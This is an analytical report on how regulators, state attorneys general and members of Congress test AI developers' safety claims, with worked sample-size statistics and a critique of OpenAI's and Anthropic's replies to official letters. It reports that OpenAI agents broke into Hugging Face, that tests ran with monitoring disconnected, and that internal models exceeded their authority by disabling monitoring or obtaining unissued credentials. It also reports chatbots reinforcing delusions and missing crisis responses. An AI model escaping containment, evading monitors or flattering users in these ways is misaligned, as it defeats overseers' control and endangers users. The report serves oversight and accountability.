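State consumer laws have similar rules, and Texas used its law to challenge a safety metric in 2024. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of under 0.001 percent. A hallucination is a false output that the software presents as fact. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company also claimed the same figure for its "critical"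 hallucination rate.

In *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, the Texas Attorney General announced on September 18, 2024 that his investigation had found Pieces' advertised metrics "likely inaccurate". He alleged that they may have deceived hospitals about how accurate and safe the company's products were. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces their patients' data in real time. The press release doesn't give the hallucination rate that investigators thought was correct or explain how they tested the advertised rate. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the state found more hallucinations than Pieces advertised or found too little evidence to support the advertised rate.

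WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) summarizes the settlement Pieces agreed to. For five years, whenever Pieces uses a metric to describe its AI's output in marketing, it must either disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations, including risks to patients, and may not mislead them about its testing methods.

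The settlement didn't include a fine, although Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as the National Law Review pointed out. Pieces said the state could release it from the agreement after one year, on request.

Pieces rejected the state's account of the case. In a statement reproduced in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it said that the agreement doesn't mention the safety of its products and that there is no evidence of any risk to the public. It told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. Pieces also said it had spent several years developing a system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by severity, because no industry-wide system exists.

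The lack of a common definition of "severe" helps Pieces only partly. Texas would have had trouble proving that the company had misclassified a given error, but hospitals had the same difficulty. If a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy and a nurse notices, Pieces might reasonably call the error severe or minor, and a hospital can't interpret the error rate until it knows which. Requiring the company to disclose its definition is a sensible remedy whether or not the rate was accurate.

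The auditor option is weaker because a hospital could learn that an auditor had approved the number without learning what it means. Neither option requires Pieces to show hospitals the underlying errors. Pieces accepted these terms voluntarily, but if a state forced a company to publish such details, the company might object that this was compelled speech.

### The sample a rare rate needs

Neither the state's press release nor the company's reply gives the number of summaries Pieces checked. Showing a rate of less than one in 100,000 requires a very large sample, even if reviewers find no severe hallucinations.

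Suppose the true rate is p and each output is independent of the others. The chance that n outputs contain no severe hallucination is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would still occur 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Setting 3/n equal to 1/100,000 gives n = 300,000.

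| Outputs reviewed, with no severe hallucination | Highest rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 per 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 30 per 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 per 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 per 100,000 |

A company could check 10,000 summaries, find no severe hallucinations and honestly believe its software is excellent, while its true rate was as high as 30 times the advertised one. If reviewers do find a severe hallucination, the company needs an even larger sample. It would need about 474,000 outputs to support the claim if the sample contained one severe hallucination, and about 630,000 if it contained two.

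According to Fierce Healthcare, Pieces had announced that its software had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so there were enough to draw a sample of 300,000. At five minutes each, checking that sample would take one person 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A company would probably use software to flag suspicious summaries for people to check, and the software would miss some errors. If the process catches only 80 percent of severe hallucinations, a sample in which none are found has to include 375,000 outputs instead of 300,000 to provide the same evidence.

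The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but they may cluster if one hospital formats its records in a way that the software misreads. A sample of 300,000 summaries from a single hospital would then provide little evidence about the error rate at other hospitals.

Officials also need to ask whether Pieces measured its error rate per 100,000 summaries or per 100,000 of something else. If it counted summaries, a rate of exactly one severe hallucination per 100,000 would mean 54 in 5.4 million summaries. If it counted individual statements and each summary had 20 of them, the same rate would mean 1,080.

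A claim that severe errors are rare takes far fewer outputs to challenge than to support. Suppose a developer claims that one in 100,000 summaries contains a severe hallucination, and an official checks 1,000 summaries chosen at random. If the claim is true, the official has about a 1 percent chance of finding even one severe hallucination and about a one in 20,000 chance of finding two or more. Finding two would therefore be strong evidence against the claim, but finding none would be very little evidence for it.

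### A detector that was 98 percent accurate

Most accuracy claims are much easier to check than Pieces' claim. Workado, a US company, advertised its AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it to be 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text. Random guessing would average 50 percent.

Even a test on 100 texts would be enough to tell these numbers apart, since a score of 53 percent would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points. Workado's main problem was the type of text. The FTC alleged that the company had developed the tool's underlying model for academic writing but sold the tool for all kinds of text. A test on student essays might have supported a claim limited to that kind of writing.

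In August 2025, the FTC finalized an order requiring Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detection products work, and to keep that evidence. An AI developer that tests its safeguards only in English and then advertises them worldwide could also lack adequate evidence for its claims.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, mostly over assurances that included no testable number. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical. The eight courts could therefore reach different conclusions about the same sentence.

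The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence (Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). They also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Savage Minds' *Defective Products*, a commentary on the suits, lists other assurances that the states challenge, including ChatGPT's "13+" rating in the App Store, the message "safe by default", and the idea that it is "a safe, youth-appropriate tool that puts safety first".

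Some of these phrases may be the states' summaries of OpenAI's marketing rather than quotations from it. If so, the states would first have to show in court that reasonable customers understood the marketing that way.

The assurances also differ in how easily evidence could contradict them. Whether testing was "adequate" is partly a matter of opinion, but whether OpenAI ran certain tests before a release is a matter of fact. A parent could reasonably take "13+" to mean that the product is suitable for a 13-year-old, and "safe by default" to mean that a new account has its protections turned on. An investigator could check both by opening an account. The claim that OpenAI "puts safety first" is the closest to puffery.

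Even a claim that a company "puts safety first" could cause it trouble, because the FTC treats an opinion as deceptive if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it. The Florida Attorney General, who brought the first state suit in June 2026, alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. If internal messages show that managers overruled their safety staff to meet a release date, the company would have difficulty defending the claim as an honest opinion.

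Such messages are useful only if they are preserved. In an August 4 letter about the break-in at Hugging Face, State attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it may have violated consumer-protection laws and asked it to preserve relevant documents.

OpenAI responded to the eight suits by saying that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. Newsroom America reported that the company pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections in the model. "Industry-leading" might be puffery, but it is an objective claim that many other products lack these protections. An official could ask which products OpenAI had compared.

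OpenAI also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Neither figure addresses the allegation about vulnerable users. If 95 percent of teenagers spent five minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other 5 percent spent three hours, the average would still be under 14 minutes. A teenager who uses it for homework may also use it to talk about suicide.

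The states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices. Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI has more safeguards, according to TheWrap. As of late November 2026, the press had reported no ruling on whether any of the challenged assurances was deceptive. In September, a federal judge returned Florida's case to state court after a dispute over which court should hear it (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

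More states followed. In late October, Texas sued OpenAI under the same statute it had used against Pieces, according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). Oregon sued on November 17 and asked for a court order stopping OpenAI from "misrepresenting the safety and age-appropriateness" of its products (Engadget's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*).

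Oregon's complaint against OpenAI shows how a state can use a measurement to challenge a general assurance. It cites the nonprofit Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI introduced in August 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), the testers sent more than 200 prompts that warranted a crisis response. In 25 percent of cases, the chatbot didn't offer a hotline, a named professional or even a general medical resource.

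Common Sense Media's 25 percent failure rate represents at least 50 failures, and the definition of a failure is unusually clear. But the group chose the prompts and decided which ones warranted a crisis response, so 25 percent isn't the failure rate among real teenagers. OpenAI could fairly ask to see the prompts, just as an official would ask to see OpenAI's. Still, telling parents that a chatbot is safe for teenagers implies that it will suggest help in a crisis. If the prompts were reasonable, the result is good evidence against that implied claim.

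The Oregon tests also avoid a weakness in the earlier suits. Fortune noted that the eight states' allegations may all date from before August, when OpenAI released the teen version. The states replied that it was far from clear that the new version was any less dangerous, but a court asked to stop OpenAI from making a claim now will want evidence about the current product.

### Figures in system cards

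Developers write system cards, unlike ordinary advertisements, largely for researchers, journalists and officials. Most customers never open one. A developer could argue that a figure on page 60 didn't affect anyone's decision to subscribe and therefore wasn't material.

This argument is strongest for a figure that appears only in the card. If a sales team sends the card to a hospital, or a launch announcement repeats the figure, customers have plainly received the claim. The FTC considers the whole course of dealing between a company and its customers, and its rules on deception cover many kinds of written statements. It would probably judge the card by how an expert reader would understand it. An expert can be expected to notice caveats, but the developer loses that advantage if its announcement leaves them out.

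OpenAI corrected the health scores it had published for Astra because it had misconfigured the tests. It had evidence when it published the original scores, but whether that evidence gave it a reasonable basis would depend on how carefully it had checked the setup and whether the results should have looked suspicious. If a customer had relied on the scores to choose a medical assistant, an official would want to know when OpenAI first noticed the error and whether it told that customer.

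An official who doubts that consumer law covers a system card can still write to the developer about the card. The doubt affects what the official can do if the evidence is weak. The FTC can seek evidence informally or order a company to supply it, but it needs a possible violation to investigate.

### Forecasts and promises

Developers often make claims about the future, such as "our next model will resist nearly all attempts to bypass its safeguards". Nobody can prove such a claim when the developer publishes it. If the model later fails, that alone doesn't show that the developer lacked a reasonable basis for the claim.

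Consumer law treats a forecast much like any other opinion. According to the FTC, an opinion can be deceptive if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it or misrepresents the basis for it, or if the audience reasonably understands it as a statement of fact. An official can therefore ask what the developer expected internally. If its engineers predicted 70 percent resistance while the company announced "nearly all", the announcement was misleading when it was published, however the model later performed.

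A forecast can also imply facts about the present. "Our next model will be safer" may lead readers to believe the developer has trained the model and has early results. An official could ask how far the work has progressed and what results the developer has.

Whether a promise is deceptive depends partly on whether the speaker intended to keep it. OpenAI's promise to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research would have been deceptive if the company had never planned to do it. Internal budgets would be better evidence of its intentions than the computing resources it later used, since plans can change for honest reasons. The FTC has also found companies deceptive for not providing services they promised. A regulator would have a stronger case over OpenAI's February 2026 promise of a "trusted contact" feature if people had paid for a subscription because of it.

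### Statements about catastrophic risk

The usual methods for gathering evidence don't work well for claims about catastrophes. If a developer has operated for 1,000 days without one, the rule used for Pieces gives an upper bound of three catastrophes per 1,000 days, or about one a year, which is too high to be reassuring. The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every day, although each new model may be more dangerous than the last.

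Developers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of whether a model can explain how to make a weapon. These tests may be the best available, but they can't replace the controlled trials that the Future of Life Institute found missing at every company it reviewed. If a developer claims that its model gives attackers little help, an official should ask which indirect tests it relied on and what result would have led it to a different conclusion.

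California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. The law defines frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

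The law limits catastrophic risk to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of several ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. OpenAI's figures on psychosis and suicidal planning concern more than a million people a week, but they fall outside this definition because those people aren't harmed in one incident.

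SB 53 protects a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. If a developer said its agents couldn't escape a test environment and sincerely believed it, but had never tried to find out, the statement might be in good faith but unreasonable. The reasonableness requirement resembles the FTC's "reasonable basis" standard, although a California court could decide that it requires less when nobody knows how to measure the risk.

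The exception makes earlier warnings important. Suppose a developer assures the public in May that its agents are contained, and one escapes in July. The escape doesn't show that the assurance was unreasonable in May, but a record of three smaller escapes in April would be much stronger evidence that it was.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can enforce SB 53 against the larger developers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In autumn 2026, he sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, which he called one of 80 known incidents. He accuses it of knowingly testing a dangerous product without supervision and of misleading consumers and the public, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. OpenAI replied that it had acted thoroughly and openly to understand and correct its models' behavior. It also said the suit singles it out for a problem all major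 AI labs face.

Other companies' escapes don't help OpenAI much against the charge of misleading the public. If the same thing was happening across the industry, OpenAI had more reason to doubt its own safeguards before it vouched for them. Bonta's figure of 80 needs scrutiny too, because an incident OpenAI discovered in September isn't evidence of what it knew in May. To judge whether a particular assurance was reasonable, a court would need to know when OpenAI learned of each incident.

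## Letters that a developer is free to leave unanswered

Most officials who write to AI companies can only request information, whereas a court can order OpenAI to show when it learned of each escape by its agents. No law obliges a company to answer these voluntary requests, in full or at all. Companies often reply anyway, but they may leave out the figure the official most wanted.

### Why officials write and companies reply

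Officials may write to find out whether they need to do more. In August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked OpenAI how it protects whistleblowers and handles conflicts of interest. They wanted to understand "whether federal intervention may be necessary" (Senator Warren's office, 2024). An evasive answer would also have been useful, because they could have cited it as a reason to intervene.

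Letters also attract publicity. Warren and Trahan shared theirs exclusively with The Verge. The Washington Post was the first to obtain the letter five senators sent OpenAI in July 2024, according to ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024). Journalists then ask the company for comment and report if it gives none.

Some of the people who send these letters also write the laws. When the Office of Senator Britt announced the December 2025 letters to eight AI companies, it listed her bills on children's online safety, including one on chatbots. A developer that hopes to change such a bill has a reason to answer its sponsor politely. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reported that OpenAI was urging Congress to adopt mandatory national safety rules in the same week that Senator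 Josh Hawley's investigation of the company became public.

Some letters carry the threat of a subpoena. Hawley chairs a Senate subcommittee, and Senate committees can issue subpoenas, so refusing him might only delay the disclosure. Greg Casar, a Democrat in the Republican-controlled House, can't make that threat on his own.

State attorneys general can sue. According to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), they told AI companies in a December 2025 letter that state laws require the companies to warn users of risks and forbid them to sell defective products or deceive customers. West Virginia's attorney general helped lead that effort, and ten months later his state was one of the eight that sued OpenAI. It isn't public whether OpenAI's response to the letter influenced the decision to sue.

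The risk of a lawsuit is also a reason to say as little as possible. Any specific statement in a reply is a new safety claim that a state could later compare with the company's internal records, so the company's lawyers may well prefer an answer that is polite, accurate and vague.

### What the letters ask for

The main letters differ in whether they ask for promises, descriptions, numbers or documents.

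| Letter | Recipients | Main request | Deadline | Public reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five senators, July 2024 | OpenAI | Promises and descriptions, in 12 questions | August 13, 2024 | Yes |
| Four senators, December 2025 | Eight companies | Promises about disclosure and research | January 8, 2026 | None has surfaced |
| 42 attorneys general, December 2025 | 13 companies | New safeguards and meetings | January 16, 2026 | None has surfaced |
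| 35 House members, June 2026 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | A briefing and answers to four questions | June 18, 2026 | None has surfaced |
| Casar and colleagues, August 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Logs, dates and counts | August 24, 2026 (OpenAI) | Yes, from both |
| Hawley, September 2026 | OpenAI | Documents and answers to 16 questions | October 1, 2026 | None has surfaced |

The July 2024 letter followed warnings from OpenAI employees that the company had rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4 Omni model. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31, almost two weeks before the deadline. He wrote that the company was dedicated to "implementing rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024).

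The senators first asked whether OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research, and they requested the actual percentage only if the answer was no. Kwon said yes, so he didn't have to give one. He also described a narrower promise than the senators had, covering 20 percent of the computing resources OpenAI "had secured" by July 2023, to be used over several years. If the company's capacity had since grown tenfold, that would be 2 percent of the new total. The Office of Senator Schatz could have prevented this by asking for the current percentage either way.

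OpenAI answered the second question more directly. Council reports in *OpenAI Reaffirms Commitment to AI Safety Following New Lawmaker Concerns* that OpenAI said that, except in specific circumstances, it would no longer enforce agreements that forbid current and former employees to criticize it. The senators then asked whether OpenAI would remove other terms that could punish critics, such as a power to stop them from selling their shares. Kwon replied that OpenAI had never canceled anyone's vested equity, meaning shares an employee has already earned. This is a partial answer, because people can keep their shares and still be unable to sell them.

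In their December 2025 letters, Senators Schatz, Britt and two colleagues asked each company to make 11 commitments, according to NBC News Clone's *Senators ask AI companies to commit to safety disclosures, citing teen suicides*, a reworded copy of an NBC News report. One was to research the long-term psychological effects of chatbots. Another was to disclose whether the company uses people's chats for targeted advertising, a factual request that is easier to check.

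*Schatz, Britt, Colleagues Press AI Companies*, from Senator Schatz's office, complains that some system cards come out after the product does, and that developers decide for themselves which releases are important enough to need one. An official could find out how common this is by asking a company how many models it released in 2025 and how many had a system card on the day of release. Without those figures, it would be hard to judge whether a company that promises timely disclosure has changed its practices.

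When journalists asked about the letters, Anthropic and Meta pointed to their transparency websites and Microsoft declined to comment. Character.AI said it was reviewing the letter. None of these is a reply to the senators, although a reply may also link to a website.

The attorneys general wanted companies to change their products. 9to5Mac lists the safeguards they requested, including independent audits, published logs of harmful incidents, and keeping safety decisions separate from revenue decisions. The letter also defines its central terms, which few of the other letters do. Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* quotes its definition of a "sycophantic" output as one that "single-mindedly pursues human approval". One example is "validating doubts", but a chatbot should validate a patient's doubts about a dangerous home remedy. The definition also covers reinforcing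 negative emotions "in ways that were not intended", so a company could argue about what it had intended. The definition works as a warning, but two graders using it to count sycophantic replies would probably get different totals.

The June letter from Representative Foushee's office (2026) concerned reports linking ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to shootings and suicides. In one case, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI's automated system had flagged the future attacker's messages, and the members of Congress wrote that OpenAI declined to share them with the police. They asked for the company's policy on notifying the police when users say they plan to harm someone. But they didn't ask how often OpenAI flags such users or notifies anyone, so the company could answer fully without revealing whether Tumbler Ridge was unusual.

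Hawley sent his letter in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" from what CyberScoop reports was a technical report the company released in late August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he also requested a wide array of documents on the incident and on OpenAI's broader policies. Existing documents are harder to tailor to a question than an answer written afterward, but a wide request gives the company plenty of room to choose which documents to send first.

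On the same day, the Office of Senator Blumenthal sent OpenAI the seven questions discussed earlier, with a deadline of September 24. In one of them, the office asks whether the company had rejected or failed to carry out any recommendation from its Safety and Security Committee, and requests the text of each. The question is well designed because OpenAI can't satisfy it by describing how seriously it takes the committee. No public reply to Blumenthal has surfaced either.

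### OpenAI's answers to Casar, one by one

Representative Casar's exchange with OpenAI is the best recent one to examine closely, because his office published the replies it received from OpenAI and Anthropic. His office had requested the release of the logs and asked 23 numbered questions, with another 33 lettered parts. OpenAI replied a week after the deadline.

The table gives each answer one of four marks. A direct answer supplies what the question asked for, and a partial answer supplies some of it. A pointer refers the official to material already public. Silence means the reply didn't address the question.

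| Request | OpenAI's response | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Release the logs of the incident | Referred to a conference talk, a blog post and outside reports | Pointer |
| What steps are you taking to prevent a repeat? | Said it is building automated shutdown | Direct answer |
| Do you commit to safeguards that guarantee no repeat? | Neither agreed nor refused | Silence |
| Will you pursue self-improving AI before those safeguards exist? | Didn't say | Silence |
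| How many times did models reach the internet without permission? | Acknowledged earlier activity in May and June but gave no count | Partial answer |
| What data did the models take, keep or expose? | Didn't say what became of it | Silence |
| Describe each test in which monitoring had been disconnected | Neither confirmed nor denied the reports | Silence |
| What danger level had you assigned to these models, when, and who decided? | Didn't say | Silence |
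| Provide the task instructions and scoring incentives | Relied on reports that describe them | Pointer |
| How often in the past year did models used inside the company exceed their authority? | Gave no number | Silence |
| Have you identified every unauthorized action, and how do you know? | Didn't say | Silence |
| Have you told law enforcement or any government agency? | Named none | Silence |

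The marks follow Casar's account in his letter of September 2, except for the direct answer, which comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). OpenAI might object that Casar missed an answer in one of the reports it pointed to. But he presented his list as a selection, so other questions may also have gone unanswered.

OpenAI directly answered only the question about what steps it had taken. This was the easiest one, because any company that has taken a step can describe it, and OpenAI had already described the shutdown work in public. The Next Web reports that, for now, automated alerts go to staff, who pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This procedure is specific enough for Casar to check by asking how many alerts went out last month, how many led to a pause, and how long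 the slowest response took.

The pointers were of some use. Casar learned from the reports that agents first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on May 26 and that its security systems flagged suspicious activity twice before the break-in. But the reports were not written to answer Casar's questions, so a reader has to work out which page, if any, answers each one.

OpenAI's silence is hard to interpret. It may have told no government agency about the incident, or it may have told several and chosen not to name them. The question about disconnected monitoring was also legally sensitive, because state attorneys general had cited the same reports six days before Casar, in their own letter accusing OpenAI of possible violations of the law.

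Anthropic did no better, by Casar's account. He had written to the company about security incidents involving its own models, and *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Representative Casar's office, 2026) reports that it didn't fully answer a majority of the questions. Anthropic also didn't say how often its internal models had exceeded their authority. Casar had asked both companies this question, so he could show that neither had answered it. But this also means that neither company looks unusually secretive, which may make both more comfortable staying silent.

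Anthropic did offer an assurance that the safeguards on its released products "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". In his reply to the company, Casar (2026) objected that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate this without the logs. He also noted that Anthropic mentioned follow-up experiments but said very little about their results. Casar had good reason to ask for those results, because they would be the obvious evidence for the assurance if the experiments tested the safeguards. He gave both companies until September 15 to answer in full, and no further reply from either has become public.

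### Contacts that outsiders can't see

Casar chose to publish the replies, but officials don't have to. In September 2025, Character.AI said it had given senators on the Judiciary Committee the information they requested, according to Axios' *Grieving parents press Congress to act on AI chatbots* (2025). The statement didn't include the senators' questions or the company's answers.

Some officials prefer a briefing to a written reply. On July 31, ten days before Casar sent his questions, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing on the Hugging Face break-in. In a briefing, staff can follow up on a vague answer immediately instead of waiting three weeks for a letter. But unless someone publishes a record, nobody else can check what the company said, and the company can more easily change its account later.

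A senator who receives a poor answer to a letter could repeat the question in writing after a hearing, and the response can become part of the public record. After Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified in the Senate in May 2025, senators sent him written questions. The official record, *Senate Hearing 119-143*, prints his responses to at least seven senators, including Schatz.

Regulators' informal contacts are harder to trace. *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a letter from Ofcom, the UK's communications and online-safety regulator, shows how little an outsider may learn about them. In March 2026, somebody sent Ofcom 13 questions about its contacts with generative AI companies over the previous two calendar years. The questions covered how many requests Ofcom had made, which companies had received them, and how many companies had complied.

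Ofcom refused on April 1 because of the cost. UK law lets it decline a request if finding the information would cost more than £450, which is 18 hours of work at £25 an hour. Ofcom confirmed that it had met several companies that might fall within the request. But it didn't name them, say what they had discussed, or answer the first question, whether it has a policy for making such requests.

This doesn't show that Ofcom's contacts were numerous or improper. The questions were precisely worded, and six asked for numbers, but the requester had defined "requests" to include all communications. Ofcom said staff in several teams would have had to search through emails, meetings and formal demands. It suggested asking about one organization over a shorter period. Staff might well be able to answer "How many formal information requests did you send OpenAI between October and December 2025?" within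 18 hours, although Ofcom warned that other exemptions could apply.

### How to word a question

Kwon's sentence about rigorous safety protocols, like almost any other sentence about safety, would answer "How do you ensure safety?" but not "What share of tested conversations failed, out of how many, and judged by whom?" If a developer replies that 4 percent of 2,000 conversations failed and that a language model judged them, the official knows there were 80 failures and can ask to see them. If the developer leaves out the total, anyone who reads the question next to the answer will notice.

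The developer could still have tested easy conversations, so the official should also ask how it chose them.

Several questions in the letters could be improved in the same way. The first column below shortens the originals.

| Question in the letter | How a company could evade it | Version that is harder to evade |
|---|---|---|
| Do you let independent experts test your systems before release? (July 2024) | "Yes" is true if one expert tested one model | For each model released in the past year, who outside the company tested it, for how many days, and was it the final version? |
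| What safeguards did you test before releasing products to minors? (June 2026) | A list of safeguards reveals no results | For each safeguard, how many test conversations failed, out of how many, and who judged them? |
| What is your policy on notifying the police about users who plan violence? (June 2026) | A company can describe a policy it rarely applies | In the past year, how many such users did you flag, how many did a person review, and how many did you report? |
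| Do you commit to safeguards that guarantee no repeat? (August 2026) | A promise costs nothing today | What share of your test runs do you monitor now, and by what date will you monitor all of them? |

In the July 2024 letter, the senators also asked how large a risk would have to become before OpenAI's monitoring was "highly likely" to catch it. A useful reply might be that the company would almost certainly notice a scam involving 500 accounts but could miss one involving 20. A developer that has never measured this threshold would struggle to invent a believable figure.

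Another way to avoid a dispute over meaning is to borrow a definition. In its July 2026 letters to chatbot companies, Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) took its definitions of "generative artificial intelligence" and "AI companion product" from the FTC's compulsory order to such companies. A company that had already answered the FTC using those definitions would find it hard to claim that they were unclear.

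Asking one thing at a time also helps. Casar's seventh question covered the steps OpenAI was taking, a guarantee for the future, and its plans for self-improving AI. OpenAI addressed the steps and skipped the rest. Numbering each part separately would have made the gaps obvious. Asking fewer questions would help too, since a company that faces 23 can answer the comfortable ones at length and still appear cooperative.

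Officials can ask precise questions only about problems they already suspect. Casar ended with a deliberately open question, asking what OpenAI still did not know about the incident. One such question is worth including at the end of a letter because, although a developer could answer it badly, the answer could also reveal a problem that nobody in Congress had thought of.

A well-worded question alone can't force a company to disclose a number. When Casar asked how often OpenAI's internal models had exceeded their authority, he gave five examples of what would count, including disabling monitoring and obtaining credentials the company hadn't issued. He also asked OpenAI to separate events in training, testing and everyday internal use. OpenAI still didn't give him a number.

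An official can at least make a company's silence easier to interpret. The letter can ask the company to answer each numbered question, writing "none" if the count is zero, "not measured" if it doesn't keep a count, and "declined", with a reason, if it won't say. If the company has assured the public that its agents are under control, "not measured" would show that the assurance wasn't based on that count.

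## Orders that a developer must answer

A company can legally decline to answer a senator's question, but declining could lead to a court case or a fine under four powers that regulators have used on technology companies in recent years.

The FTC can issue a 6(b) order, which requires a company to file a special report for a study of its industry. When it suspects a violation, it can also send a civil investigative demand, a subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony. In the EU, the AI Office can request information from developers of general-purpose AI models under Article 91 of the AI Act. Australia's eSafety Commissioner can send a transparency notice, which requires an online service to report how it meets the country's online safety expectations.

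| | FTC 6(b) order | FTC civil investigative demand | AI Act request (Article 91) | eSafety transparency notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A study, with no suspected violation | A possible violation about which the recipient may have information | A need to check compliance with the AI Act | The service falls under the online safety expectations |
| Who issues it | The FTC's commissioners, by vote | A commissioner, under a resolution of the full FTC | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The eSafety Commissioner |
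| What it can demand | Written answers, data and documents | Documents, written answers and testimony | Technical documentation and other information needed to assess compliance | A report in a form the commissioner chooses |
| Deadline | 45 days in the 2025 chatbot orders | Set in each demand | Set in each request | Set in each notice, at least 28 days |
| Penalty | Daily fines for a late report, and possible prison for a willfully false one | Contempt of court, if a judge orders an answer and the company still refuses | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher | Up to A$687,500 for the company in the 2023 X Corp case |
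| Challenge | Petition the FTC to limit or cancel it | Petition the FTC, or oppose it in court | Ask the EU's Court of Justice to review a fine | Judicial review in the Federal Court |

### Reach and penalties

The FTC can issue a 6(b) order without suspecting a violation, so it can use one to question several competitors at once. A civil investigative demand requires a possible violation, but the FTC can send one to someone other than the suspect, such as an outside research group that holds a developer's logs.

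The AI Office can ask about fewer subjects. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, it can use Article 91 to request the information a developer needs to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. Article 53 deals mainly with technical documentation and copyright. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. An exaggerated advertisement doesn't break either article. The AI Office could ask about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania, but it would probably have to treat this harm to users as a risk that OpenAI must assess under Article 55.

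Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office sent its first requests on August 29, 2026. If the answers aren't sufficient, the office can run its own tests on the model under Article 92.

Under EU law, the AI Office can also send a "simple" request for information about certain AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them. The company may ignore the request, but the Commission can fine it for giving incorrect or misleading information in reply. US senators have no comparable way to penalize a misleading reply to an ordinary letter, although lying to Congress can be a crime in some circumstances.

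The penalties also discourage different kinds of bad answer. The FTC Act originally set the fine for a late special report at $100 a day, starting only after the company has ignored a warning for 30 days. The amount has since been raised for inflation, but a large developer could easily afford it. Anyone who willfully makes a false statement in the report, however, risks up to three years in prison, so the official who signs it has a personal reason to check the numbers. The EU can instead fine the company, up to a maximum of €600 million for a developer with worldwide revenue of €20 billion.

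To enforce a civil investigative demand, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance. It can't fine a company for ignoring the demand, and the company is in contempt only if it disobeys the court. A company that objects can first petition the FTC, normally within 20 days, but the petition becomes public. A company that wants to keep an investigation quiet may therefore negotiate with FTC staff instead.

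None of the four powers can obtain a measurement that a developer never made. Companies answer the FTC's 6(b) orders from information they hold or control. They may have to calculate new figures from old records, but a developer that never tested how its chatbot responds to 14-year-olds will have no test result to report.

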